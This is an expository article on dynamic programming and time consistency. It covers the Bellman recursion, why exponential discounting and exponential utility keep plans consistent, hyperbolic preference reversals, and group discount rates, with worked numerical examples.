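# Exponential utility, exponential discounting and time consistency in dynamic programming

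## Planning backwards and what time consistency means

Dynamic programming is a method for solving decision problems over several dates, such as when to sell a house or how fast to spend savings. The planner starts at the last date and works out the best action in every situation that could arise then. The planner then moves back one date and does the same, assuming the later actions will be carried out as planned, and repeats this until reaching the present. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed the method in the early 1950s, and it is now standard in engineering and economics.

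A plan made this way is useful only if the planner will still want to follow it at later dates, a property economists call time consistency. Two exponential formulas are well known for ensuring it. Exponential discounting shrinks the weight of a reward by the same factor for each further period of delay. Exponential utility makes a person's dislike of a given gamble independent of how much that person already has. In both cases, the passing of time or reward already received only multiplies the planner's objective by a positive constant, which does not change how the options rank. Whether other formulas also ensure time consistency depends on what a later evaluation consists of, and the literature is often imprecise about this.

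### The parts of a decision problem

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) gives the example of someone who owns two gold mines and one delicate machine. At each stage, for as long as the machine works, the owner sends it to one of the mines. With some probability, it digs out a fixed fraction of the gold remaining in that mine and survives. Otherwise, it digs nothing and breaks for good. Each mine has its own probability and fraction.

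The *state* is the information on which the dynamics and the current choice depend: here, the gold left in each mine and whether the machine still runs. The *action* is the choice of mine. Each stage brings a *reward*, the gold dug up, and the *return* is the sum of all rewards over the horizon. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action at every point the process might reach. For the two mines the best policy is simple: send the machine wherever the expected haul, divided by the chance of a breakdown, is larger. (That shortcut fails in more complicated problems, as Bellman noted.)

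Bellman's main point was that the owner only needs a rule that gives the decision for the current state, and doesn't have to settle the whole sequence of decisions in advance. Comparing every possible sequence quickly becomes hopeless, and it is close to impossible when chance is involved.

A *utility function* U turns an amount of return into a number, and the planner prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If U is a straight line, the planner cares only about the expected return; if it bends downward, the planner is risk-averse. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure amount that the planner values the same as the gamble. For example, if the planner would swap a coin flip between 10 and 0 for a sure 4, but for nothing less, the flip's certainty equivalent is 4. A *discount function* weights a reward according to when it comes. If a reward one year away has a weight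 of 0.9, then 100 next year counts as 90 now.

### The Bellman recursion

Number the dates from 0 to T − 1. Write s for the state at date t, d for the action, r for the reward that date brings and s′ for the next state. The probabilities of r and s′ may depend on the date, on s and on d, but on nothing else in the past. Let V(t, s) be the highest expected reward that the planner can collect from date t to the end, starting in state s. After the last date there is nothing left to collect, so V(T, s) = 0. At every earlier date,

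V(t, s) = max over d of E[ r + V(t+1, s′) | s, d ].

The planner computes V for the last date, then for the date before it, and so on, recording the maximising action in each state at each date. These actions make up the optimal policy.

The proof takes three steps, and each rests on one property of expected total reward.

1. *Additivity.* Take any plan at all, and let G be the reward it yields from date t onwards. Then G = r + G′, where G′ is the reward from date t + 1 onwards.
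2. *The tower property of conditional expectation.* An expectation formed now equals the average, over what one might learn, of the expectations one will form after learning it. In symbols, E[G′] = E[ E[G′ | what the planner knows at t + 1] ]. So the plan is worth E[ r + E[G′ | what the planner knows at t + 1] ].
3. *Monotonicity.* The inner expectation can never exceed V(t+1, s′), because from s′ onwards the past has no influence on what can happen. Raising the inner value in one state, without lowering it in any other, cannot lower the outer average. The plan is therefore worth at most E[ r + V(t+1, s′) ], and a plan that continues optimally from every s′ reaches this bound.

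Choosing the best d then gives the recursion. The third step lets the planner deal with each future state separately, without weighing one against another.

Backward planning also works with operations other than sums and expectations. In *Building up time-consistency for risk measures and dynamic optimization*, De Lara and Leclère (2015) studied criteria that combine amounts first over time and then over chance. They proved that such a criterion unrolls into a step-by-step recursion if both operations are monotone and if they commute, meaning that a known present amount can move outside the operation over chance. Expectation commutes with addition, since E[c + D] = c + E[D] for a known c. It also commutes with any rule of the form α(c) + β(c)D, provided β(c) is not negative, which covers discount factors and products of rewards. Backward planning therefore works with multiplication by a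 known non-negative factor as well as with addition, and the exponential formulas rely on this.

### Time consistency

Bellman stated the result as the principle of optimality: whatever the first state and first decision were, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state that results. Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018), in *Risk averse stochastic programming*, called this formulation "quite vague" because it leaves open what "optimal" means at a later stage. The meaning is obvious for expected total reward but has to be defined for other criteria.

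The usual approach attaches a separate problem to every date and state. The problem P(t, s) is to choose the actions from date t onwards, starting in state s, that are best under the evaluation used at t. Björk and Murgoci (2008), in *A Theory of Time Inconsistent Optimal Control*, describe this step as embedding the original problem, P(0, s₀), in a family of problems. A plan that solves P(0, s₀) is time-consistent if its remaining part solves P(t, s) at every later date t and every state s that the plan can reach. A planner who optimises again at a later date then has no reason to change the plan.

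This definition includes the later problems, which the initial criterion does not determine. Karnam, Ma and Zhang (2017) use that freedom in *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time-Inconsistent Optimization Problems*. In one of their examples, the criterion subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, and later selves reject the initial plan. If the weight on variance changes with time and wealth in the right way, the same plan stays optimal throughout. It is therefore a little careless to call a single criterion consistent or inconsistent, because consistency is a property of a whole family of evaluations.

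When several plans are tied as optimal at the start, De Lara and Leclère require only that at least one of them survive re-optimisation, since others may be optimal by accident. Pichler and colleagues give an example where this matters, in which the criterion is the larger of the first-stage cost and the worst second-stage cost. Suppose the first stage costs 10, and the planner can choose a second stage that costs at most 3 or one that costs at most 7. Both plans score 10, so both are optimal at the start, but a later self who looks at second-stage costs would reject the one that could cost 7. Expected return avoids this problem because an improvement on any branch with positive probability raises the total.

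Definitions also differ in how much of the tree they cover. *On the Volatility of Optimal Control Policies* (2020) calls a plan *weakly* time consistent if the rest of it stays optimal as long as everyone has followed it so far. A plan is *strongly* time consistent if the rest of it stays optimal whatever anyone did before. The definition above is the weak one. Backward planning for expected reward also guarantees strong time consistency, because the planner solves for every state, including states reachable only by mistake.

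All this assumes that a plan is a rule rather than a fixed list of moves. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, consider a manager who computes at the start how much stock to move at each date. If the model is exact, the list stays optimal. If a disturbance pushes the stock off its predicted path, a manager who recomputes will generally get different numbers, and the first plan looks inconsistent. A rule that gives the decision as a function of the current stock avoids this problem. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) makes the same point when it compares solutions expressed as random variables with feedback rules.

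Sometimes the obvious state holds too little information. Carpentier and colleagues add a limit on the probability of a bad final outcome. Suppose a reservoir manager must keep the probability of the final water level passing a flood mark to at most 5 per cent. The best plan might accept an even chance of a flood in one very wet branch, which has a probability of one in ten, and no chance of a flood elsewhere. A manager who reaches that branch and applies the 5 per cent limit afresh must reject the plan. Carpentier and colleagues concede that keeping the limit fixed is a naive way to pose the later problems. They restore consistency by letting decisions depend on the probability distribution of the state as well as on the state itself, but the resulting recursion is intractable in practice.

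### Markov and stationary policies

Time consistency is easy to confuse with two simpler properties, which describe what a policy takes as input. A *Markov policy* picks the action from the current state and date and ignores the rest of the history. A *stationary policy* ignores the date as well. Time consistency concerns agreement between evaluations, so a plan can be time consistent and still depend on the date or the past.

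The best policy for selling a house before a deadline depends on the date. Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a rejected offer is lost. In the last week the seller accepts any offer, for an expected price of 0.5. A week earlier the seller should therefore accept only offers above 0.5. This makes the expected price with two weeks left 0.625, which is the threshold for the week before that. The policy is Markov but not stationary, because the threshold falls as the deadline nears. The seller has no reason to change the plan in a later week, since the remaining thresholds are still optimal then.

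A plan can also depend on history and still be time-consistent. Suppose a sales agent earns a bonus if the year's total reaches a target. How hard the agent should push in December depends on sales since January, even if the December market is the same either way. The plan is time-consistent because the agent foresaw this in January and still agrees with it in December. Adding the running total to the state, a step known as state augmentation, can turn such a plan into a Markov policy, but time consistency does not require it.

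A plan can also be Markov without being time-consistent. Under hyperbolic discounting, where impatience is strongest for short delays, the plan that looks best at the start of an ordinary Markov problem is a Markov policy, but later selves still reject it.

Economists also use "stationary" in a different sense, to describe preferences. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) calls preferences stationary if, judged from a single date, postponing two dated payments by the same length of time never changes which one a person prefers. Preferences are time-invariant if the person's ranking of payments depends on their amounts and their delays from the date of judgement, but not on that date itself. Halevy proved that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, but these properties of preferences do not determine whether the best policy is stationary.

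### Judging the whole return or only what remains

Suppose a planner has already collected some reward, y, and reconsiders the plan. The planner can judge actions by the whole return, including y (*total-return evaluation*), or apply the same criterion only to the reward still to come (*remaining-return evaluation*).

For expected return, it makes no difference whether the past is counted, because it adds the same amount y to every option's score. Pichler and colleagues use both versions. Their general definition of a time-consistent policy counts only remaining costs, while their condition for the two-stage case includes the first-stage cost. The two versions give the same ranking when the criterion has a property they call translation equivariance, which means that adding a known amount to the total raises the criterion by exactly that amount. A criterion without this property can rank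 the same actions differently under the two versions.

The difference becomes large when the utility function is curved. Let R be the whole return, and suppose the planner maximises E[U(R)], where U can be any utility function. A later self who knows the history h and uses total-return evaluation maximises E[U(R) | h]. By the tower property, the initial score is the average of these later scores, weighted by the probability of each history. If another continuation scored higher at a history that the plan reaches with positive probability, switching to it there would raise the initial score, so the plan would not have been optimal. Every expected-utility maximiser is therefore time-consistent under total-return evaluation, although the plan may have to keep track of y.

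Under remaining-return evaluation, the later self instead maximises E[U(R − y) | h], and the splicing argument fails because the initial score is no longer an average of the later ones. People who call a utility function "time-inconsistent" usually assume this evaluation, often without saying so. Their claim may be correct, but it applies to a planner who forgets past reward at each new date, and a given person may not plan that way.

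Evaluating total return does not always make plans time consistent. The splicing argument requires the criterion to be an expected utility, which a criterion containing a variance is not, and it requires every self to compute the same return. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), consumers add up utility from the first date, including utility from past consumption, which is "historically given". They still abandon their plans unless the discount function is exponential, because the weight on each date depends on its distance from the present, which changes as time passes.

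### A two-stage decision

In a small example of the two evaluations, a fair coin adds 100 or 0 to the agent's return at the first stage. The agent sees the result, then chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0.

| Coin adds | Whole return: sure 4 | Whole return: gamble | Remaining return: sure 4 | Remaining return: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 110 or 100 | 4 | 10 or 0 |
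| 0 | 4 | 10 or 0 | 4 | 10 or 0 |

An agent who maximises expected return plans the second stage first. The gamble is worth 5 and the sure amount 4, so the agent gambles whichever way the coin lands. At the first stage, the whole problem is therefore worth 50 + 5 = 55. Comparing the complete plans gives the same answer, since gambling in both branches is worth 55, gambling in only one is worth 54.5, and never gambling is worth 54. Counting the 100 does not change the choice, because the gamble is then worth 105 and the sure amount 104.

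For a risk-averse agent, the columns can differ. Under remaining-return evaluation, the agent faces the same choice in both rows and must decide the same way in each. Under total-return evaluation, the choice also depends on the return so far, so an agent who minds a gamble less when richer might gamble after receiving 100 but take the sure 4 after receiving 0.

When the evaluations conflict, a planner can respond in several ways. A *precommitted plan* is the best plan by the first evaluation, carried out whatever later selves prefer. A *naive planner* re-optimises at each date without having foreseen doing so, like the consumer Strotz calls a spendthrift. In an *equilibrium plan*, no single later self gains by departing from the plan, given what the selves after it will do. Karnam and colleagues point out that an equilibrium plan usually has a different value at the start from the precommitted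 one, and that precommitment is the natural model when a contract binds the parties for its whole term. In the example, the agent who maximises expected return gambles in both branches under all three approaches.

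## Exponential discounting and plans that reverse

Expected return counts a reward the same whenever it arrives. Discounting makes a reward's weight depend on its delay, which gives a planner a new reason to disagree with its earlier choices. When a reward that was a month away is due tomorrow, its weight may have grown faster than the weights of the alternatives. If so, the plan that looked best at the start may look wrong when it is time to act.

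### Why exponential weights keep a plan intact

Let b be the one-step discount factor. A reward at date n, judged from date t, then has the weight b^(n−t). Economists often write b as exp(−ρ), where ρ is the discount rate. The weight then splits into two factors:

exp(−ρ(n − t)) = exp(ρt) · exp(−ρn).

The factor exp(−ρn) is the weight that the planner gave the same reward at date 0. The factor exp(ρt) is positive and does not depend on n. If r(n) is the reward at date n, adding up everything still to come gives

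Σ exp(−ρ(n − t)) r(n) = exp(ρt) · Σ exp(−ρn) r(n),

where both sums run from n = t to the end. At date t the planner therefore maximises a positive multiple of the part of the original objective that is still open, and the options keep their order.

With uncertain rewards, the planner maximises the conditional expectation of this sum, given what has happened so far. The constant moves outside the expectation, so the splicing argument for expected return carries over. The Bellman recursion needs only one change:

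V(t, s) = max over d of E[ r + b V(t+1, s′) | s, d ].

Strotz explained the idea with calendar years. Under exponential discounting, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Someone who planned in 1956 how to divide their spending between the two years has no reason to change the plan in 1957.

### Why no other delay-based weights will do

Under delay-based discounting, a reward's weight depends only on how long after evaluation it arrives. A choice between two dated rewards shows why Strotz's consumers keep to their plans only if the discount function is exponential.

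Let w(x) be the weight of a reward x periods away, with w(0) = 1 and all weights positive. At date 0, the planner compares a reward A due at date x with a reward B due at date x + y, and prefers B if B·w(x+y) > A·w(x). At date x, A is available immediately and B is y periods away, so the planner prefers B if B·w(y) > A.

These two tests agree for all amounts only if w(x+y)/w(x) equals w(y). Suppose the first number were larger. One could then pick amounts for which A/B lies between the two, and the planner would choose B at date 0 and switch to A at date x. If the first number were smaller, the planner would switch the other way. Consistency in every possible choice therefore requires

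w(x + y) = w(x) w(y) for all x and y.

In whole periods, this gives w(2) = w(1)², w(3) = w(1)³ and so on, so the weight at delay n must be bⁿ, where b = w(1). In continuous time, taking logarithms turns the condition into Cauchy's equation, f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), where f = ln w. Any solution that is continuous at even a single point is a straight line through the origin, so w(x) = exp(−ρx).

Strotz reached the same result by calculus. His consumer spreads a fixed stock of goods over time, and the best plan makes discounted marginal utility equal at every date. How steeply consumption rises or falls therefore depends on the percentage rate at which the discount function falls. Every future date is closer for a later self, who will choose the same path only if that percentage rate is the same at every delay. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and saw no obvious reason why people would have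 such a discount function.

The proof does not require impatience. A planner with b = 1.05, who prefers to have good things later, is just as consistent over a finite horizon as one with b = 0.95.

### A reversal in numbers

Suppose a planner uses a hyperbolic discount function that gives a reward x days away the weight 1/(1 + 0.2x). The planner can choose a reward of 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31.

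| Judged from | Value of 100 on day 30 | Value of 110 on day 31 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 14.29 | 15.28 | 110 |
| Day 25 | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| Day 30 | 100 | 91.7 | 100 |

On day 0, the planner intends to wait for the larger amount. On day 25 the two options are equally attractive, and after that the planner prefers the smaller amount. The preference reverses because an extra day's delay reduces a payment's weight by a larger proportion when the payment is near. Seen from day 0, moving a payment from day 30 to day 31 multiplies its weight by 7/7.2, or 0.972. Moving it from today to tomorrow multiplies its weight by 1/1.2, or 0.833. Waiting for 110 instead of taking 100 is worthwhile only if this factor is above 100/110, or 0.909, so the planner waits in the first case but not in the second. An exponential discounter applies the same factor to every extra day and so makes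 the same choice throughout.

A planner who foresaw the reversal might pay to remove the tempting option. Many people give both answers in the table. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use the same amounts and dates in *Time Consistent Discounting* as their example of a common human preference.

### Weights attached to calendar dates

The uniqueness result requires weights to depend only on delay. Strotz pointed out that this is only one way to discount. Someone might value champagne on 26 September more because the day is close, or because it is their birthday. In the second case, the weight doesn't change as the day approaches.

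Lattimore and Hutter allowed for both possibilities by letting the planner use a different list of weights at each date. Let w(t, n) be the weight that the planner at date t gives to a reward at date n. They proved that the planner is time-consistent in every environment exactly when each later list is a multiple of the first. In symbols, for each t there must be a number c(t) such that

w(t, n) = c(t) · w(1, n) for every n from t onwards.

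One direction follows from the same factorisation. For the other, they considered an environment with only two options, a reward at one date or a reward at another, with the amounts chosen to make the options equally good under the first list. A consistent planner must find them equally good at date t too, which fixes the ratio of the two weights. Repeating this for successive pairs of dates shows that a single multiplier works for all of them.

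The first list can therefore have any shape, provided that later selves keep to it. For example, a planner who gives full weight to every reward before some fixed date and none afterwards is consistent. Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, gives another example, of someone who values consumption more in summer than in winter. He traces the general result to a 1976 paper by Burness that received little attention.

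Another of Drouhin's examples shows that a hyperbolic discount curve does not always make plans reverse. Suppose dates count from a fixed origin, and the planner at date t gives a reward at date n the weight t/n. At date 5, a reward x days away has the weight 5/(5 + x), which is 1/(1 + 0.2x), the same hyperbola as in the table. This planner also prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30. Thirty days later, at date 35, the 110 due tomorrow has the weight 35/36 and counts as 106.9, which is more than the 100 available today, so the planner still waits. The plan holds because moving to a later date multiplies the weights of all remaining rewards by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

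This planner has the same preferences on the first day as the one who reverses, and the two differ only in what happens to the curve as time passes.

### An agent that postpones forever

An inconsistent agent can lose far more than the difference between 110 and 100. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives equal weight to the current step and the next one, and ignores all later steps. At each step the agent can collect a reward or wait, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on.

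At the first step, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At the second step, it can also consider the 3/4 available at the third, so it waits again. At every step it intends to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter eventually stops waiting. With b = 0.9, the first four rewards, discounted to the first step, are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so the agent plans to collect 3/4 at the third step and never wants to change that plan.

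The agent fails because its horizon moves forward with it, not just because the horizon is short. An agent with a fixed horizon, caring about the first two steps and nothing later, would collect 2/3 at the second step. Programs for two-player games often have a moving horizon too, because they search a fixed number of moves ahead from each position. Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare there because most games do not offer rewards that keep growing with delay.

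They also asked whether small departures from consistency could do similar damage. Their measure is regret, judged by the first list of weights: the value of the best plan minus the value of what the re-optimising agent actually does. The distance D(j, k) between the lists used at dates j and k is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, over all dates that both lists still cover. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret is at most

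ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t−1, t),

where t is the first date at which the best plan has no more than ε of expected value left to collect. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function therefore do little harm, and neither does cutting the function off at a very distant horizon.

If every distance equals some small δ, the bound is roughly t times δ. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a case where regret comes close to this bound, so small errors can add up over a long horizon. Rescaling a list changes the distances but not the choices, so it makes sense to rescale the lists to match as closely as possible before applying the bound. For the agent that looks two steps ahead, each list is a distance of 1 from the next. This distance alone exceeds the agent's regret of 2/3, so the bound doesn't show that the regret is small.

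### Three properties, any two of which imply the third

The results so far fit Halevy's scheme, described earlier, in which any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. To prove this, suppose a person, judging in week 0, finds 100 in week 4 as good as 105 in week 5.

1. By time invariance, moving everything forward a week changes nothing. Judging in week 1, the person finds 100 in week 5 as good as 105 in week 6.
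2. By stationarity, the person can bring both payments a week closer without changing the comparison. Judging in week 1, they find 100 in week 4 as good as 105 in week 5.

This is the original comparison made a week later, so the person is time-consistent. The other two cases use the same steps in a different order.

Delay-based discounting is time-invariant by definition, so a delay-based discounter is consistent only if their preferences are also stationary. For a weighted sum of rewards, this means the discounting must be exponential. The planner with weights t/n is consistent but not stationary, and so cannot be time-invariant. Someone who discounts exponentially with b = 0.95 in January and b = 0.8 in March has stationary preferences both times, but will still abandon plans, because powers of 0.8 are not a fixed multiple of powers of 0.95.

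Most experiments cannot separate these cases, because participants answer all the questions on one day. Halevy asked students in economics tutorials to choose between $100 immediately and a slightly different amount a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and another amount in five weeks. Four weeks later, the students made the second choice again, with the $100 now available immediately.

Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time-consistent, including 15 whose preferences were not stationary. Another 25 had stationary preferences in week 0 but were inconsistent because their preferences had changed by week 4. Only 12 fitted the usual account of inconsistency, in which preferences are time-invariant but not stationary, and only 3 of those 12 were more impatient when the money was immediate. A second version of the experiment, with 59 students, gave similar proportions, but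 5 of the 6 students who fitted the usual account were more impatient when the money was immediate.

The experiment used small sums and a delay of one week, and some researchers argue that choices about money are a poor guide to preferences about consumption. Some students may also have changed their minds because they were short of cash. Halevy suggests that this was true of many of the 25 students who took the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, only 4 of whom had time-invariant preferences. Still, the results make it hard to treat impatience about immediate rewards as the main source of inconsistency.

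### An unknown hazard rate

People often say that only exponential discounting keeps a planner consistent. A good way to test this claim is to start with a practical reason to discount, which is that a promised reward may never arrive. A borrower may default. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen, which crows may eat first. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a reward disappears, given that it has survived so far. If the planner knows that the rate is a constant λ, the reward survives x days with probability exp(−λx), so the planner discounts exponentially.

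In 1998, Peter Sozou considered a planner who knows that the rate is constant but not what it is. Suppose the planner's beliefs about λ have the density 5 exp(−5λ), which has a mean of 0.2 per day. The probability that the reward survives x days is then an average of exponentials:

∫ 5 exp(−5λ) exp(−λx) dλ = 5/(5 + x) = 1/(1 + 0.2x),

where the integral runs over all positive λ. This is the hyperbola from the table once more. On day 0, the planner prefers 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30, but would also take 100 today over 110 tomorrow. Neither answer is a mistake. A promise that survives for 30 days is probably one of the safer ones, so an extra day at that point carries little risk.

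If the reward is still there on day 30, the planner uses Bayes' rule to update the density, multiplying it at each λ by exp(−30λ), the probability of surviving this long at that rate. After rescaling, the new density is 35 exp(−35λ), and the average hazard rate has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.03 per day. The chance of surviving one more day is 35/36, so the 110 is worth 106.9 and the planner waits as intended.

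The same thing happens for any beliefs about the hazard, constant or not. If S(n) is the probability, judged at the start, that the reward survives until date n, then the probability judged at date t is S(n)/S(t). Dividing by S(t) multiplies every weight by the same positive number, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) proved a more general result for planners who maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule and have a delay-based preference for earlier rewards. They are consistent if and only if that pure time preference is exponential, whatever the hazard and whether or not the planners know the hazard.

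The slogan is therefore true only if the same discount function applies afresh at every date, and it is false for discount functions observed on a single day. A planner who ignored the evidence of the first 30 days and still assumed an average hazard of 0.2 would reverse the plan. But one who meets a new borrower each month might show the same impatience each time without ever abandoning a plan.

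Dasgupta and Maskin similarly distinguish two uses of the term "hyperbolic discounting", one comparing different decisions and the other comparing the same decision at different times. They argue that Sozou's model cannot explain why people put off an unpleasant job, such as a tax return, as the date they chose for it approaches. They are right that the model rules out such reversals, but they go too far in adding that the planner should become "even more resolved" to keep to the plan. In the example, the 110 is worth 1.07 times as much as the 100 on day 0, and the multiple is exactly the same on day 30.

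Their own explanation relies on rewards that may arrive early. Suppose the blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Blackberries are the better food but usually ripen later. The bird first watches the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As days pass without ripe berries, the chance of an early meal shrinks. This reduces the value of waiting for blackberries more than the value of waiting for raspberries, because blackberries are the better meal, and eventually the bird does better by switching. An observer would see a preference reversal, but a planner could have adopted the rule "switch if nothing has ripened by this date" at the start and would still agree with it later.

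### Groups with different discount rates

Averages of exponentials also arise when several people plan together. Suppose every member of a group discounts exponentially, but at different rates. Each member alone is consistent, but Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, concluded that the group cannot be unless one member dictates. Their result covers every Pareto efficient way of combining the members' preferences, meaning that the group never picks an option if another would be better for someone and worse for no one. In *Collective Time Preferences*, they note that the conflict arises even when all the members get the same utility from consumption at any given moment.

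Suppose a group has two members, with one-step discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and discounts rewards using the average of their weights. The group can have 100 at date 2 or 130 at date 3, and both members value the amounts equally apart from timing. At date 0, the average weight is 0.53 for date 2 and 0.427 for date 3, so the options are worth 53 and 55.5, and the group plans to wait. At date 2, the average weight on a reward one period away is 0.7, so the 130 is worth 91 and the group takes the 100.

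In the hazard example, Bayes' rule shifted belief towards the lower rates as time passed, which prevented this reversal, but the group started again at date 2 with equal shares. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, showed that a group maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities is consistent exactly when each member's influence at date t is proportional to their initial influence times their discount factor to the power t. Under this rule, the members' shares at date 2 would be 0.76 and 0.24, the 130 would be worth 104.7, and the group would keep to its plan.

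Millner and Heal therefore argue that Jackson and Yariv's theorem depends on an unstated assumption of time invariance. A group of people with different discount rates can be consistent or time-invariant, but not both. Millner and Heal make the same objection to Jackson and Yariv's laboratory evidence, in which people chose on behalf of a group whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of these "social planners" showed a present bias, and Jackson and Yariv classed fewer than two per cent as time-consistent. But the participants never revisited their choices, so the experiment tested stationarity rather than time consistency.

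The drawback of consistency is that influence moves steadily towards the more patient members. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the patient member holds more than 99 per cent of the influence by date 10. Whether this is fair depends on whether the group should take the past into account. Millner and Heal imagine twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. One spends quickly and the other saves. A time-invariant planner who returned ten years later would ignore this history and take money from the saver to make the shares equal again. They suggest that most people would find this unjust, since the spender has already had the benefit of her share.

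They find time invariance more realistic when the members of the group change. If a country has an oil deposit that will last for generations, the people alive at each date will decide how much to extract, and they may give no weight to what earlier generations wanted. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, analysed a related problem in which a government maximises the discounted lifetime utilities of people now alive and people not yet born. When the government's discount rate differs from that of its citizens, its discount function can become a mixture of two exponentials, and its best plan is inconsistent. They say the inconsistency arises because each new government leaves out the preferences of people who have died.

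## Exponential utility and how past reward factors out

By the time a later self chooses, the date has changed and some of the reward has already arrived. The reward already received can change which gambles a risk-averse planner will accept. Exponential utility removes this effect by the same algebra as exponential discounting, with reward in the exponent instead of time. To keep the effect of utility separate from that of discounting, we assume for now that the planner does not discount.

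### Why the reward in hand drops out

The utility function is U(x) = −exp(−ax), where a is positive and measures risk aversion per unit of reward. Suppose the planner has already collected c, and let Z be the uncertain reward still to come under some continuation of the plan. Then

exp(−a(c + Z)) = exp(−ac) · exp(−aZ).

The planner knows c by now, so exp(−ac) can move outside the expectation. Conditional on the history h,

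E[U(c + Z) | h] = exp(−ac) · E[U(Z) | h].

The left side is the score under total-return evaluation, and the right side is the score under remaining-return evaluation multiplied by a positive number that is the same for every continuation. The two evaluations therefore rank continuations identically. By the splicing argument, any expected-utility maximiser is time-consistent under total-return evaluation, so a planner with exponential utility is time-consistent under both.

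The certainty equivalent makes the point in units of reward. Setting −exp(−am) equal to E[−exp(−aX)] and solving for m gives the entropic certainty equivalent,

m = −(1/a) log E[exp(−aX)],

where log is the natural logarithm. If X rises by a known c, m rises by exactly c. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, call this shift additivity. It is the property that Pichler and colleagues call translation equivariance. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) illustrates it with an agent that may stop at any step and take the value of continuing as a sure payment. The agent makes the same decision however much it has accumulated. Among curved utility functions, only the exponential ones have this property.

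For intuition, suppose rewards are never negative and the planner wants the total to reach a hidden target, drawn from an exponential distribution with rate a. A total of x reaches the target with probability 1 − exp(−ax), which is U(x) + 1, so maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the chance of reaching the target. If the planner has collected c without reaching it, the remaining distance has the same distribution as the original distance, because the exponential distribution is memoryless. If the planner has already reached it, later choices make no difference. In both cases, the planner has no reason to let c affect later choices. A constant hazard rate leads to exponential discounting for the same reason, with time in place of reward.

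The factorisation requires two conditions. First, a must stay the same. A planner who starts with a = 0.05 and later judges with a = 0.1 may well abandon the plan, as may someone whose discount factor changes between January and March. Second, the state must contain everything relevant to future rewards. Exponential utility removes only the effect of past winnings as wealth, so if they came from a slot machine with unknown odds, the planner should still remember them as evidence about the odds.

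### The two-stage decision with exponential utility

In the earlier example, a fair coin adds 100 or 0, and the agent then chooses between a sure 4 and equal chances of 10 and 0. With a = 0.1, the gamble's certainty equivalent is

−10 log((exp(−1) + 1)/2) = 3.80,

so the agent takes the sure 4. Counting the first-stage reward changes the comparison after a lucky coin from 3.80 against 4 to 103.80 against 104, and the agent still takes the 4. The expected values of exp(−0.1 × whole return), which the agent wants to be small, show the factorisation at work.

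| Coin adds | Sure 4 | Gamble | Gamble ÷ sure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00003043 | 0.00003105 | 1.020 |
| 0 | 0.6703 | 0.6839 | 1.020 |

The extra 100 makes both numbers in the first row about 22,000 times smaller than those in the second but does not change their ratio. Judged from the start, a wrong choice after receiving 100 would lower the agent's certainty equivalent by only about 0.00001. The agent would still judge it wrong, both at the start and after receiving the 100.

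At the first stage, the coin alone is worth −10 log((exp(−10) + 1)/2) = 6.93. Adding the 4 that follows in either case gives 10.93 for the whole problem.

With a = 0.05, the gamble is worth 4.38, so the agent gambles in both branches, and the whole problem is worth 18.11. The agent is indifferent between gambling and not gambling when a is about 0.082. Its choice depends on a, not on how the coin landed.

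Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show with a Taylor expansion that, for small a, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean minus a/2 times the variance. For the second-stage gamble with a = 0.1 this gives 3.75, close to the exact 3.80. For the coin it gives 50 − 125 = −75, which is impossible for a gamble that cannot lose money. The approximation is accurate only when the stakes are small compared with 1/a.

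The true value of 6.93 is itself odd. An agent with a = 0.1 would swap an even chance of 100 for a sure 7, and raising the prize to a million would add less than 0.001 to the gamble's value. U can never rise above zero, so increasing an already large gain adds almost no utility. A value of a that gives sensible answers for stakes of 10 may therefore be unsuitable for stakes of 100. The planner cannot fix this by becoming less risk-averse after a gain, because its decisions would then depend on past reward again.

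### The multiplicative recursion

Let W(t, s) be the lowest value of E[exp(−aZ)] that the planner can achieve from date t onwards, starting in state s, where Z is the total reward from then on. (The planner minimises because U has a minus sign.) After the last date Z is zero, so W(T, s) = 1. At every earlier date,

W(t, s) = min over d of E[ exp(−ar) W(t+1, s′) | s, d ].

The proof is the same as for expected reward, except that a product replaces the sum. If Z′ is the reward from date t + 1 onwards, then exp(−aZ) = exp(−ar) · exp(−aZ′), and the planner will know r at date t + 1. Multiplying by the positive number exp(−ar) preserves inequalities, so the other two steps still hold.

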